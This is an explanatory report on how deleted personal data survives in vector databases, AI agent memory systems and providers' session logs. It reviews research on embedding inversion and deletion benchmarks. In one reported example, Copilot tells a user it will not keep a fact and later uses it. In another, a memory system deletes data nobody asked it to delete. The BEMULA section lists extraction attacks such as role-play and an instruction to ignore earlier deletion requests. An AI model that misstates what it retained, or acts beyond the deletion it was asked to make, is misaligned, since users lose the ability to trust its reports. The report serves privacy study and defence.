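When a file expires, an employer can delete the file's embeddings from its own vector database, and searches will stop returning them. But many vector databases only soft-delete an embedding, which leaves its numbers on the disk, and someone who can read the disk may be able to turn those numbers back into text. Overlapping teams at Trinity College in Connecticut studied what remains after deletion in two 2026 papers. One team read deleted embeddings from storage, and the other looked for traces of deleted records in later search results.

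### How an HNSW index searches

The simplest way to find the embeddings closest to a query is to compare the query with every embedding. This takes twice as long whenever the collection doubles, so large databases use an index that checks a small share of the embeddings and usually finds the closest ones. A common choice is HNSW ("hierarchical navigable small world"). *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) describes it as a layered network in which each embedding is a node linked to a limited number of nearby nodes.

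The bottom layer contains every node. Each higher layer contains a smaller random selection, so its links cover longer distances. If one node in 16 goes up to each next layer, an index of 5,000 nodes has about 310 in the second layer, 20 in the third and one in the fourth. A search then works like this:

1. It starts at a fixed entry node in the top layer.
2. It moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the query, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer than the current node.
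3. It drops to the next layer and continues from the same node.
4. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best candidates instead of a single node, explores their neighbours and returns the closest.

To add an embedding, the software runs a similar search to find its neighbours and links them to it in both directions. Each node can hold only a fixed number of links, so when a neighbour's list is full, the software drops some of them. Many links therefore run only one way.

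### Why the software leaves a deleted node in place

Each node lists the nodes it links to, but not the nodes that link to it. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) identify this in *MERIT* as the main reason deletion is hard. To remove a node cleanly, the software has to find every node that links to it, remove those links and add new ones so that searches don't reach a dead end. Storing the incoming links would double the link data and slow every change, while searching for them adds work to each deletion.

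Wu and colleagues compared three existing deletion methods on the Deep10M test set. Deleting an embedding took 2 to 14 times as long as adding one to the same kind of index. Even the slowest method needed only about a millisecond per deletion, so deletion time is a poor reason for an employer not to erase one person's data. It does matter for services that constantly replace embeddings while answering queries.

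Soft deletion avoids the work by flagging the node. Searches still pass through the node but leave it out of the results. This can improve accuracy. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks*, a 2025 paper on deletion methods, describes an experiment that removed 80 per cent of the embeddings in stages. By the end, searches on an index with flagged nodes found about 5 to 10 percentage points more of the correct results than searches using the paper's own removal method, but they were much slower. Wu and colleagues warn that flagged nodes can also reduce accuracy as they accumulate, because a search with limited computation uses some of it on nodes it can't return. Databases therefore tend to remove flagged nodes later, by merging parts of the index or rebuilding it.

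Some HNSW software can instead put a new embedding in a deleted one's place. According to *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024), this can leave other nodes with no incoming links, so searches never reach them. An employer using similarity search to handle an erasure request could then overlook a record that nobody had deleted.

Wu and colleagues propose a method that deletes an embedding nearly as efficiently as adding one. They evaluate it on speed and search accuracy, so a database operator who used it would still need to check separately that the deleted embedding was gone from the disk.

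### Turning an embedding back into text

Someone who has an embedding can often work out what text produced it. Morris and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Vec2Text, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). It needs access to the embedding model that the database used and a large collection of ordinary text. Running that text through the embedding model produces millions of pairs, each containing a text and its embedding. One language model learns from these pairs to guess a text from its embedding. A second model, the corrector, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and rewrites the guess to bring the two closer. It repeats this until the match stops improving.

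In its strongest reported setting, the original method recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts (roughly 25 words) exactly. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same kind of models for newer embedding services, but allowed up to five corrections per text and used a less thorough search for the best wording. For an OpenAI embedding model, they recovered 24.5 per cent of general instructions written for chatbots, 14.4 per cent of Wikipedia passages and 47.4 per cent of instructions about health, ignoring differences in capitalisation. All these texts were 60 to 80 characters long.

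The health figure comes from prompts on health topics, whose repetitive phrasing ("What are the symptoms of...") may have made them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not test clinical notes or measure how often they recovered names, so the figure doesn't mean that an intruder could read half of a hospital's records. They also ran no comparison without the embedding, so they can't tell how much of the text the language model would have guessed anyway. Still, training for the OpenAI model took only about two and a half days on five professional graphics cards, which a determined intruder could afford.

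In the grievance example, the memory entry is probably easier to reconstruct from its embedding than a passage from the file would be, because an embedding has the same number of values however long the text is. The entry is one sentence, close to the length that Elaasar and Lopes tested, while a passage from the file would be several times longer.

### What Ghost Vectors found on the disk

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 embedded Wikipedia articles into each of three systems, deleted 10 per cent of them and searched storage for the deleted embeddings. The evidence is much stronger for one system than for the other two.

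After a record was deleted from ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, the database returned nothing for it, but the database's folder stayed the same size. By reading the index file directly, researchers extracted all 500 deleted embeddings, which were practically identical to the originals.

The researchers tested an HNSW index in FAISS, a search library. That index has no delete function, and trying to remove a record produces an error. The researchers had selected 500 records as "deleted", but FAISS had never deleted them, so finding them in storage was inevitable and does not show that a deletion failed. The result is still a useful warning to developers who build on that index, because they would have to hide deleted records themselves and rebuild the index to remove them.

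The researchers could not read the storage format of the third system, Weaviate. They inferred that the embeddings remained because the database grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. The increase is consistent with soft deletion, since a database that records deletions first and cleans up later would grow at first, but it doesn't establish how long the embeddings stayed. The paper asserts that Pinecone, a hosted service, behaves the same way, yet lists it among the systems to test in future research.

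### How much text came back

Chakraborttii and colleagues then ran Vec2Text on the recovered embeddings, using an existing corrector without further training. On 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5 per cent of person names, 46.4 per cent of locations and 6.2 per cent of organisations.

Some of these could be lucky guesses, or names that are common in the remaining records. The researchers therefore looked at the 50 deleted records with the most distinctive contents, whose names and places appeared nowhere in the live data. They recovered at least one such detail from nine of them (18 per cent), which is better evidence of a leak than the larger percentages. This figure may still overstate the risk for a grievance file, because the corrector had learned from text similar to Wikipedia, and the language model behind it may already have known the names of people famous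 enough to have an article.

For whole texts, the paper uses ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the original wording a reconstruction contains in the same order.

| Text behind the embeddings | Records | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patient histories | 1,000 | 0.290 |
| Wikipedia articles | 500 | 0.207 |
| Biographies of living people | 98 | 0.185 |
| Synthetic clinical records with invented names | 1,000 | 0.085 |
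| Wikipedia articles, after noise had destroyed the embeddings | 500 | 0.073 |
| Text embedded with an OpenAI model | Not given | 0.020 |
| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | 0.005 |

The row with destroyed embeddings is the most useful baseline for the other rows. The researchers added so much random noise that the embeddings no longer resembled the originals, but Vec2Text still scored 0.073. They interpret this score as text that the noise failed to protect. More likely, it reflects the common words that fluent English shares with almost any article. The paper mainly compares its scores with 0.000, the result for encrypted embeddings, which makes the recovery look larger than it was. On Wikipedia, the gain over the noise baseline is about 0.13.

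Names can leak even when the score is low. On the synthetic clinical records, Vec2Text recovered 49.9 per cent of patients' surnames, though it reproduced little of the wording and never recovered a date of birth or a medical record number. When the researchers gave it 200 sets of random numbers instead of embeddings, none of the surnames it produced belonged to a patient.

On real intensive-care notes, reconstruction almost completely failed. Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute this to the corrector's unfamiliarity with clinicians' shorthand, and they raised the score to 0.232 by training it further on medical text and searching more thoroughly for wording. That score covers only "retained" records, of which there may have been only about 20, since 80 of the 100 notes seem to have gone into training. The result suggests that a specialised corrector could work on medical notes, but it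 doesn't show how well.

The paper also claims that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the database used. The researchers tested this by checking whether three other embedding models rated their finished reconstructions as similar to the originals. This test shows that the reconstructions were on the right subject, but not that the attack works on another model's embeddings. The score of 0.020 on OpenAI embeddings suggests that it didn't. Elaasar and Lopes succeeded with an OpenAI model because they trained their own inverter for it. Using an unusual embedding model therefore delays an attacker but doesn't give lasting protection.

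*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which reproduces the Vec2Text work, considers adding noise to stored embeddings as another possible defence. Noise also makes searches less accurate. With the smallest amount Chakraborttii and colleagues tried, the Wikipedia score fell to 0.083, close to guesswork, but searches found only 56 per cent of the results they should have.

Deleted face embeddings can identify people without being turned back into photos. The researchers matched deleted embeddings with other photos of the same people that were still in the database, and identified the right person out of 158 in 99 per cent of cases. This is unsurprising, because soft deletion had not changed the embeddings. A company under an order like Everalbum's could therefore soft-delete its face embeddings and still hold data that can be used to recognise the people in them.

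### Who could read the deleted data, and for how long

The attack requires the raw database files. A database administrator, someone who steals a backup or someone who finds a badly configured cloud folder might get them, but an employee who asks an agent about a deleted grievance can't. Anyone with the files could also read every live record, so the additional harm from the attack falls on people whose data the employer had said was deleted.

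An intruder may be able to read deleted text without reconstructing it from embeddings. ChromaDB keeps its metadata in SQLite, a small general-purpose database. According to the paper, SQLite's ordinary delete command leaves a row's contents on the disk until something overwrites them. If a vector database stores its text passages the same way, a deleted passage may still be readable on the disk. An employer should check for surviving passages before addressing embeddings.

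Chakraborttii and colleagues call the threat "indefinite", but they acknowledge that some systems physically remove deleted embeddings later, in batches, a process often called *compaction*. The paper doesn't report checking storage again after compaction, so its experiments show only that the embeddings were not removed immediately. The delay depends on the product, version and settings, and the Weaviate result applies to version 1.26.6.

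An employer that runs its own database can measure how long deleted embeddings remain in its files. It can insert a test record, note the embedding's exact numbers, delete the record, run whatever clean-up the product offers and search the raw files for those numbers. If the files are encrypted or compressed, it will need the product's own tools to read them. Customers of a hosted service can't inspect the files, so they need a written commitment on when compaction removes deleted data and how long the provider keeps back-ups.

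Rebuilding the index from the remaining records is another option, as long as the employer also destroys the old files. In the paper's comparison of remedies, rebuilding has the same recovery score as soft deletion because the comparison assumes that the attacker copied the files before the rebuild. According to the paper's limitations section, an early copy would also defeat its own remedy, which is to encrypt embeddings and destroy the keys. That remedy is discussed later in this report.

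The paper cites EDPB guidelines that poorly support its claims that erasure must be "verifiable and irreversible" and must include back-ups. Those guidelines, *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020), cover only requests to remove links from the search results for a person's name. They explain that such a request normally leaves the data in the search engine's index and cache, and that search engines have to erase it fully only in exceptional cases. The EDPB's factsheet on the guidelines, *Search engine delisting* (2026), also distinguishes delisting from erasure. Article 17(1) of the GDPR is a better basis for arguing that soft deletion may breach the regulation, but it applies only if the leftover embedding is still personal data. The section on regulators discussed that question.

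The paper also counts a recovery rate of 0.2 or more as a meaningful risk and describes this threshold as consistent with the "Safe Harbor" method in HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. But Safe Harbor is a list of identifiers to remove from a record, such as names, so the threshold appears to be the researchers' own.

### Whether a deleted record changes later searches

A node flagged as deleted can still influence searches that pass through it. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether an outsider could use this influence to detect a deleted record with only ordinary queries. The paper defines a record as fully erased when search results are indistinguishable from those of a database that never contained it.

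In one experiment, researchers put 500 invented patient records into ChromaDB and chose 18 as targets. For each target, they adjusted a query until the target came first in the results. They then averaged the embeddings of the top five results, deleted the target, ran the query again and measured how far the average had moved. Doing this with three random seeds gave 54 comparisons. The deleted records never reappeared, either in this experiment or in checks on other databases.

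The average moved by a median of 0.152, compared with 0.041 when the researchers instead deleted a similar record from outside the top five. Deleting the target caused the larger shift in 53 of the 54 comparisons. The paper reports that an attacker could detect the deletion with 61.1 per cent accuracy from five queries. Mukkuzhi and colleagues conclude that a deleted record leaves a "ghost neighborhood" in the index.

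A database that kept no trace of the deleted record would produce about the same shift. When the first result disappears, the other four move up and a new record takes fifth place. The average of the five embeddings then moves by one-fifth of the distance between the deleted record and its replacement. A shift of 0.152 implies a distance of 0.76, or a cosine similarity of about 0.71, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. That is an ordinary gap between two short records about different patients. The paper's worked example has the same problem. It replaces one of three results and attributes the shift of 0.188 to old links in the index, but the three positions alone account for it.

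The comparison with a similar record doesn't solve this. That record was outside the top five, so deleting it should not have changed them, and almost any target would have passed the test. The shift of 0.041 is the more puzzling result, because the top five changed when a record outside them was deleted. This could be a real effect of changes to the index, but the paper treats it as background.

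The strongest evidence against a ghost comes from the paper's test of remedies, in which Mukkuzhi and colleagues rebuilt the index from scratch without the deleted record and measured the same shift of 0.152. The rebuilt index never contained the record, so it has no old links to it. The result is much better evidence that the shift comes from losing a relevant record, which is the intended effect of deletion, than that rebuilding failed. Mukkuzhi and colleagues interpret it as a failure of rebuilding.

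The proposed repair restores the links that existed before the record was added, and supposedly reduces the shift to 0.0012. By the paper's definition of the shift, the replacement would have to be almost identical to the deleted record. The test may have measured something else, but the paper doesn't explain what.

The detection rate is also weak evidence. The paper gives no baseline for guessing, and 61.1 per cent corresponds to 33 correct answers out of 54. If each guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right, guessing would do at least that well about 7 per cent of the time. The attacker must also query the database before and after the deletion, and suspect that a particular record is gone. Anyone who ran the earlier query already has the record's text, so the later query reveals little more than that the record was deleted.

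A better experiment would build two indexes from the same records, in the same order and with the same random seed, except that one would also include the target and then delete it. Any difference between their results for the same queries would be a real trace of the deleted record. HNSW could plausibly leave one, because adding a node can remove links between its neighbours and other nodes, and deleting the node may not restore them. The trace would be slightly different links between other people's records, and nobody could read the deleted text from them.

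## Assistants and memory systems asked to forget

Reading a soft-deleted embedding requires access to the database's files. Recovering something from an agent's memory can be much easier, because the agent repeats it in ordinary answers. Users who want an agent to forget something can press a delete button, if that copy has one, or tell the agent to forget it. In 2026 several researchers tried one or both methods on commercial assistants and open-source memory software, and the information often survived.

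### How an agent's memory grows

Developers who want an agent to remember its users often add a ready-made memory program, such as the open-source mem0. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, explain that these programs follow the same loop:

1. New messages arrive from the user.
2. The program searches the memory for related entries by comparing embeddings.
3. It gives a language model the new messages, the entries it found and a few recent messages.
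4. The model writes new entries, which can be facts, corrections to older facts or a summary of the conversation.
5. The program computes an embedding for each new entry and indexes it, so that later searches can find it.

Because the third step includes existing entries, the model writes memories from other memories. In the grievance example, the agent saved one sentence about the dispute on 10 February. Suppose it used that sentence on 13 February in a summary of the manager's week. Suppose it then used the summary in March to add "handles staff disputes at the warehouse" to a profile of the manager. If the manager then deletes the original sentence, the summary and the profile remain. Unless the developer has recorded which entries the model received, nothing in the store connects the profile to the sentence.

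Such a store holds mostly text the model wrote. Ameur and colleagues ran a small model on long conversations from a public test set, and it wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages. They had planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in the conversations, and the model copied 14 of them exactly into its memories. A larger model, run on twice as many conversations, copied 60 of 71. Models that write better memories probably also preserve more of what users later want deleted.

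ChatGPT now writes much of its memory in the background. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version, launched in April 2024, saved details only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a process that builds a picture of the user from past chats, and in June 2026 it began releasing a more capable version. The process also revises old entries, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This is harder to deal with than a list of saved notes for someone who wants a fact deleted, because the user may never have asked ChatGPT to remember the fact, and a memory that combines several chats has no single chat to delete.

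### What each delete button removes

ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini store chats separately from the information they save about a user. Each has several controls, most of which remove only one kind of copy.

| Product | Control | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Delete a chat | The chat | A saved memory made from it |
| ChatGPT | Delete a saved memory | The memory, although logs of it can last 30 days | Mentions in past chats |
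| ChatGPT | "Don't mention this again" | Nothing: ChatGPT should just bring the detail up less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| ChatGPT | Turn off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Copilot | Delete a chat | The chat | Saved memories made from it |
| Copilot | Turn off the chat history setting | Inferences from past chats, after 30 days | Saved memories |
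| Copilot | Delete the activity history | The record of past activity in Microsoft 365 apps | Text already saved in files |
| Gemini | Delete a prompt | The prompt | Other replies that depend on it |
| Gemini | Delete a chat (2024 rules) | The chat and its activity record | Conversations that human reviewers had checked |

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists five sources that ChatGPT may use to personalise answers: past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. To remove a saved memory's contents completely, users have to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information and every other copy, including those in archived chats, files and connected apps. Disconnecting an app stops future access, but any information ChatGPT has already taken from it remains in past conversations.

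Users also cannot easily check that they have deleted everything. ChatGPT offers a summary of what it remembers and may list the sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that both may be incomplete. Deleted information can also return. One option deletes the remembered information in the summary and turns memory off but leaves the chats in place, so ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again.

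Microsoft tells Copilot users who want to remove something completely to delete the saved memory and then switch off the chat history setting. Microsoft then deletes everything Copilot has inferred from past chats, not just the unwanted inference. On a work account, switching off the setting may also delete memories drawn from the user's work content. Microsoft says that clearing the whole activity history still leaves content that users have saved in their files.

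Google also separates the two kinds of memory. Its *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes one feature for saving facts and preferences and another for consulting past chats. People with personal accounts can delete their chats, but Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* says that people with work or school accounts can't, because an administrator controls their activity records. An employee who pastes a colleague's medical details into Gemini by mistake therefore needs the administrator's help to remove them. Under its rules in May 2024, Google also kept conversations that human reviewers had read or annotated, even after the user deleted the activity.

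### Facts that came back

In August 2026 Olga Ohrimenko, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, tried to make all three products forget something. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives one example for each product.

The user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact they had shared, but it reappeared in the next exchange. The user also removed a sensitive fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information but later referred to it, because the fact was still in the chat.

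The Gemini example is more interesting because the user did delete every message that mentioned Paris by name. The user had told Gemini "I live in Paris" and asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. After the deletions, the remaining conversation included a warning about swimming in the Seine and a list of museums that began with the Louvre. When the user asked for a job application paragraph that named a preferred city, Gemini named Paris. The conversation took place outside France, so Gemini is unlikely to have got the answer from the user's location.

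Gemini could do this without recovering a deleted message, because anyone who read the rest of the chat would have guessed Paris. A search for the word "Paris" would not have found the messages that suggested it.

Limiting how much of a conversation the model sees doesn't necessarily stop it from using older information. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, a small OpenAI model received only the last five messages for each reply. The user revealed a location in the first message. By the eighth, the model could no longer see that message but still used the location, because its reply in the fourth message had carried the information forward. Deleting old messages on a schedule could fail in the same way, as long as the conversation continues.

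These are single examples chosen to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how often it occurs. The ChatGPT and Copilot results are also roughly what a careful reader of the companies' instructions would expect, since both companies explain that deleting a saved memory is not enough. Deleting the whole Gemini chat would have removed the clues about Paris. The more serious fault is that Copilot told the user it would not keep the information, and most people would believe it and do nothing more. Ohrimenko notified the companies, which acknowledged the reports. She proposes tracking which messages were in the model's context when it wrote each reply, and deleting the affected replies too, as a later section describes.

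### Deleting a message but not its summary

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often information survives when an agent deletes a message but keeps the summary. They used LongMemEval, a public set of long chat histories with questions about the user. They inserted *canaries* into these histories, which are invented secrets whose later appearance indicates a leak. Each canary was a sentence such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". There are billions of possible codes, so a model that produced the right one had almost certainly read it in the memory.

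The researchers built memories that stored the user's messages in full, as a list of key personal facts, or as one-sentence summaries. After deleting a canary, they tried to extract it by asking for it directly, asking what the agent recalled about the user, and posing as a developer who needed a memory dump. They compared five ways of handling the deletion. The table gives the results for memories stored as key facts with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google.

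| Deletion mode | Original message | Summary | Canaries still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Unchanged | Unchanged | 21% |
| Message only | Canary removed, but the old embedding kept | Unchanged | 21% |
| Message, then new summary | Canary removed and the message embedded again | Written again from the cleaned message | 0% |
| Full purge | Canary removed and the message embedded again | Canary removed and the summary embedded again | 0% |
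| Redaction | Canary replaced with a redaction marker | Canary replaced with a redaction marker | 0% |

Deleting only the message had no effect on canaries that had reached the summary. The result was similar with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, where 22 per cent remained recoverable. When the memory held full messages and no summaries, deleting the message cut recovery on Gemma from 79 per cent to zero.

The 21 per cent figure is low mainly because the model had left most of the canaries out of its key facts before anyone deleted anything. A summary can easily omit a meaningless code. A grievance, an illness or a home address is much more likely to count as a key fact, so a larger share of real deletion requests could concern information that the summary has kept.

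The zeros may also overstate how well deletion works. The researchers counted a canary as recovered only if the agent reproduced it exactly, and two of the successful modes worked by removing that exact string from the summary. An employer can remove a customer number this way, but not a complaint that the summary describes in new words. Regenerating the summary from the cleaned messages is more promising because nobody has to find the paraphrase, but it doesn't help if another message repeats the information. The deletion test used only 50 chat histories, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether anything was recoverable from embeddings or caches.

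Developers still have a good reason to summarise, even though a simple deletion misses the summary, because a summary exposes less of what the user said. In a larger test with 500 histories, storing key facts instead of full messages cut the share of canaries that the researchers could extract from Gemma's memory from 73 to 29 per cent. The share of ordinary questions that the agent answered correctly fell only from 57 to 52 per cent.

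### Six memory systems told to forget

Chen and colleagues ran the deletions themselves. BEMULA, a benchmark that Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, introduced in October, tests whether a memory system can carry out a deletion when the user simply asks for one. It contains 50 invented users with long chat histories and 135 requests to forget something, of six types:

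- a single fact, such as a medical examination in December 2024;
- several facts at once;
- a whole category, such as everything about the user's finances;
- something the agent could infer but the user never stated, such as how long the user has lived at an address;
- everything from a certain period;
- an old fact that the user wants to replace with a new one.

A system that never stored a fact would appear to have forgotten it perfectly. To avoid crediting such systems, Xie and colleagues made two versions of each chat history that differ in only one exchange. In one version, the user asks the agent to forget something and the agent confirms it. In the control version, small talk of similar length replaces that exchange. If a user mentions plans to study critical care nursing, for example, a system gets credit for forgetting this only if it answers correctly after the control version and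 reports that it doesn't have the information after the version with the request.

A request passes only if the system gets every related question right. It has to store the fact in the control version, stop giving it out after the request and still learn similar facts later. It also has to withstand five kinds of attack:

- an indirect question;
- a role-play in which the agent has full access to the user's records;
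- an instruction to ignore earlier deletion requests;
- a yes-or-no guess;
- a question that pieces the fact together from related ones.

Finally, it has to answer three questions about facts the user never asked it to forget, so wiping the whole memory doesn't count as success.

Xie and colleagues ran six memory systems on two or three language models each. LangMem with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, passing two of 135 requests (1.5 per cent). SimpleMem passed one with the same model, and no other combination of memory system and model passed any. For comparison, they tested models that had the full transcript in their prompt and no separate memory, and one of these passed a single request.

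The pass rate makes the systems look worse than they are, because one wrong answer fails a request. Requests average about 15 questions, including the three about unrelated facts. If a system answered each question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would still pass only about a fifth of the requests. Poor recall also lowers the score, since a system gets no credit for forgetting what it couldn't answer in the control version. The separate scores are more informative. Each table cell gives the percentage with GPT-5.6-Luna, a model from OpenAI, followed by that with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

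| System | What it can do with a request | Forgot the information | Kept unrelated facts | Withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | Delete the notes it retrieves at that moment | 38 / 41 | 20 / 74 | 26 / 36 |
| A-MEM | Rewrite related notes, but not delete them | 33 / 30 | 59 / 54 | 25 / 21 |
| LightMem | Nothing until a later clean-up | 18 / 13 | 88 / 94 | 18 / 10 |
| SimpleMem | Nothing once it has written a note | 16 / 18 | 83 / 85 | 19 / 20 |
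| Simple message store | Nothing | 15 / 13 | 67 / 65 | 13 / 12 |
| mem0 | Delete a fact, if its own model decides to | 9 / 17 | 80 / 87 | 5 / 13 |
| Full transcript, no memory | Follow the instruction in its prompt | 27 / 54 | 73 / 46 | 28 / 33 |

Most of the systems failed because the request never changed what they had stored. The simple message store saved the request like any other message, so a request that repeats the fact, such as "Please forget that I had a routine physical examination in December 2024", adds another copy of it. mem0 can delete facts while it processes new messages, but it usually didn't, and its failed answers mostly repeated the information word for word.

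LangMem forgot more, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it also deleted facts no one had asked it to delete, including a user's street address. This would be a problem for an employer if the agent also lost a note under a legal hold, though an employer that cared only about erasure might welcome it. DeepSeek with the full transcript couldn't delete anything, but it often refused to answer questions about unrelated facts, saying it didn't have the information.

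Replacing an old fact with a new one worked much better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62 per cent of the time. But the old value usually stayed in memory, and at least 69 per cent of the attacks to recover it succeeded. An agent can therefore give a user's new address when asked and still store the old one, which would matter to someone who had moved to escape an abusive partner.

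BEMULA tested whether memory systems would act on a deletion request written as an ordinary sentence, so it never sent them a delete command. The researchers switched on LangMem's deletion feature, which is off by default, but left the rest to each system. The results therefore don't measure what happens when a user presses a delete button or a developer calls a delete function, and they don't cover ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. The chat histories were synthetic, and a language model graded the answers, although a human checker agreed with it on 98 of 100. The practical lesson for employers is to send deletion requests to the memory program as explicit commands and not rely on the agent to interpret them.

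### What a delete command leaves in mem0's files

Ameur and colleagues tested deletion in mem0 using explicit commands. They gave an unmodified copy of version 2.2.1 six user messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets: a door code, a building manager's name and a confirmation number from a vet. mem0 wrote 11 memories. The researchers then handled an erasure request the way mem0 is designed to be used, by searching for memories on each topic and calling the delete function on every match.

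This removed three memories, and none of the remaining ones mentioned a secret, but the researchers searched mem0's files and found all three secrets. A user questioning the agent would have had good reason to think the deletion had worked.

The secrets survived in two places. One was the SQLite file where mem0's vector database kept its data, which is unsurprising because SQLite leaves deleted data on the disk. The other was a history database where mem0 records changes to each memory. When a user deletes a memory, mem0 writes a new copy of its text to this database, which also stores raw messages.

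In a longer run with 60 messages and a larger model, mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, and six secrets remained in the history database. The paper doesn't give the number of secrets in the messages, so we can't calculate a rate. Both tests are small and cover one version of one program with its default settings. However, the cause is a design choice in the software, so the old text should survive in any installation that uses the same history table. Reading it requires access to the files, as with soft-deleted embeddings, but no special technique, because it is stored as plain text.

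Ameur and colleagues mainly propose encrypting each memory and, when a source is deleted, destroying the keys to everything derived from it, which a later section covers. To make this work with mem0, they had to stop the program from writing its history to disk. That removes a record that can help explain an agent's answers, like the old versions of Copilot memories that Microsoft keeps. An employer that wants such a record needs to give it its own retention period and include it in every erasure request.

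## Logs of agent sessions

mem0's history table can help explain how a memory changed. To find out why an agent gave a wrong answer or sent a file to the wrong person, an employer needs a fuller record of the session, including what the agent read, which programs it used and what they returned. That record can contain the same information the employer has promised to delete.

### What a session records

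Agent software can keep several kinds of record:

- The *transcript* contains the user's prompts and the agent's replies.
- *Tool calls* are the agent's instructions to other programs, such as a file reader or a search engine. Logs usually store each call with its result.
- *Screenshots* show the web pages or apps the agent operated. The agent needs them to find buttons and check what its last action did.
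- A *trace* is a timed record of every step, which developers use to find faults. It often includes each step's full input and output.
- *Safety records* contain scores from classifiers, which are programs that check prompts and answers for misuse, and sometimes the text that triggered an alert.

A single tool result can enter all of these. In the grievance example, the agent calls a file reader, and the tool-call log stores the text it returns. The model keeps nothing between steps, so the agent's software normally sends it the whole conversation at each step, including earlier results. If the agent takes ten more steps and the trace stores every input in full, the trace contains the file ten times. The agent quotes the complaint in its answer, which puts it in the transcript. If the agent opened the file in a browser, there is also a screenshot, which a text search for the employee's name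 won't find. If the complaint describes a threat of violence, a classifier may flag the session, and the provider may keep the text for much longer than usual.

Some of these copies leave the provider. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a feature that sends traces from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to a monitoring service the customer chooses. After delivery, that service's retention rules apply. Deleting the source data also doesn't delete the provider's copies. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that deleting data in a connected app, such as an email in Gmail, does not delete anything from the user's Gemini activity.

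### How long providers keep the records

The table compares the three companies' published terms, with the date of each entry in brackets. The OpenAI entries draw on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, *ChatGPT agent* and *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Anthropic publishes its consumer terms in *How long do you store my data?* and its main business terms in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

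| Terms | Deleted chats | Agent screenshots and browsing data | Flagged for safety review | Seen by human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Up to 30 days (Nov 2026) | ChatGPT agent, now withdrawn: up to 90 days after deletion (Sept 2026). Cloud browser: cookies until cleared, no period for screenshots (Nov 2026) | Longer than 30 days if security or the law requires it, no maximum (Nov 2026) | No separate period (Sept 2026) |
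| Anthropic, consumer | Up to 30 days (July 2026) | No separate period (July 2026) | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 (July 2026) | No separate period (July 2026) |
| Google, consumer | Users can delete at any time; otherwise 18 months by default (May 2026) | Remote browser data: users can delete at any time, no fixed period (May 2026) | Longer if needed to prevent abuse, no maximum (May 2026) | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the chat (May 2026) |
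| OpenAI, business | Up to 30 days after a request through the compliance API (June 2026) | ChatGPT agent, now withdrawn: up to 90 days after deletion, with custom retention policies respected (Sept 2026) | Longer than 30 days if security or the law requires it, no maximum (Nov 2026) | No separate period (Sept 2026) |
| Anthropic, business | Up to 30 days (June 2026) | Computer-use screenshots stay on the customer's systems (Dec 2026) | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 (June 2026) | No separate period (June 2026) |

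Google's retention periods for consumer accounts may not apply to work and school accounts. Google covers work and school accounts in separate Workspace terms, last updated on 6 October 2026.

The exceptions matter more than the 30-day figure most users see. Suppose a manager with a personal Claude account pastes a quoted threat from a grievance file into a chat, a classifier wrongly flags it, and the manager deletes the chat the next day. Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifier's score for seven. Anthropic also keeps classifier results for business customers with zero data retention. A score reveals much less than the text, but it is probably still personal data if it remains linked to an account.

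Google justifies its three-year exception differently. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so deleting the account's activity doesn't delete them. This gives the account holder some protection but does little for an employee whom a manager named in the chat, because the employee's name was in the text and not in the account details. When Gemini operates an Android app, it takes screenshots of whatever the app displays, and trained reviewers look at them if the user's "Keep Activity" setting is on. Google keeps chats for 72 hours when the setting is off, but the experimental Gemini Agent works only when it is on, so users of that agent can't get the shorter period.

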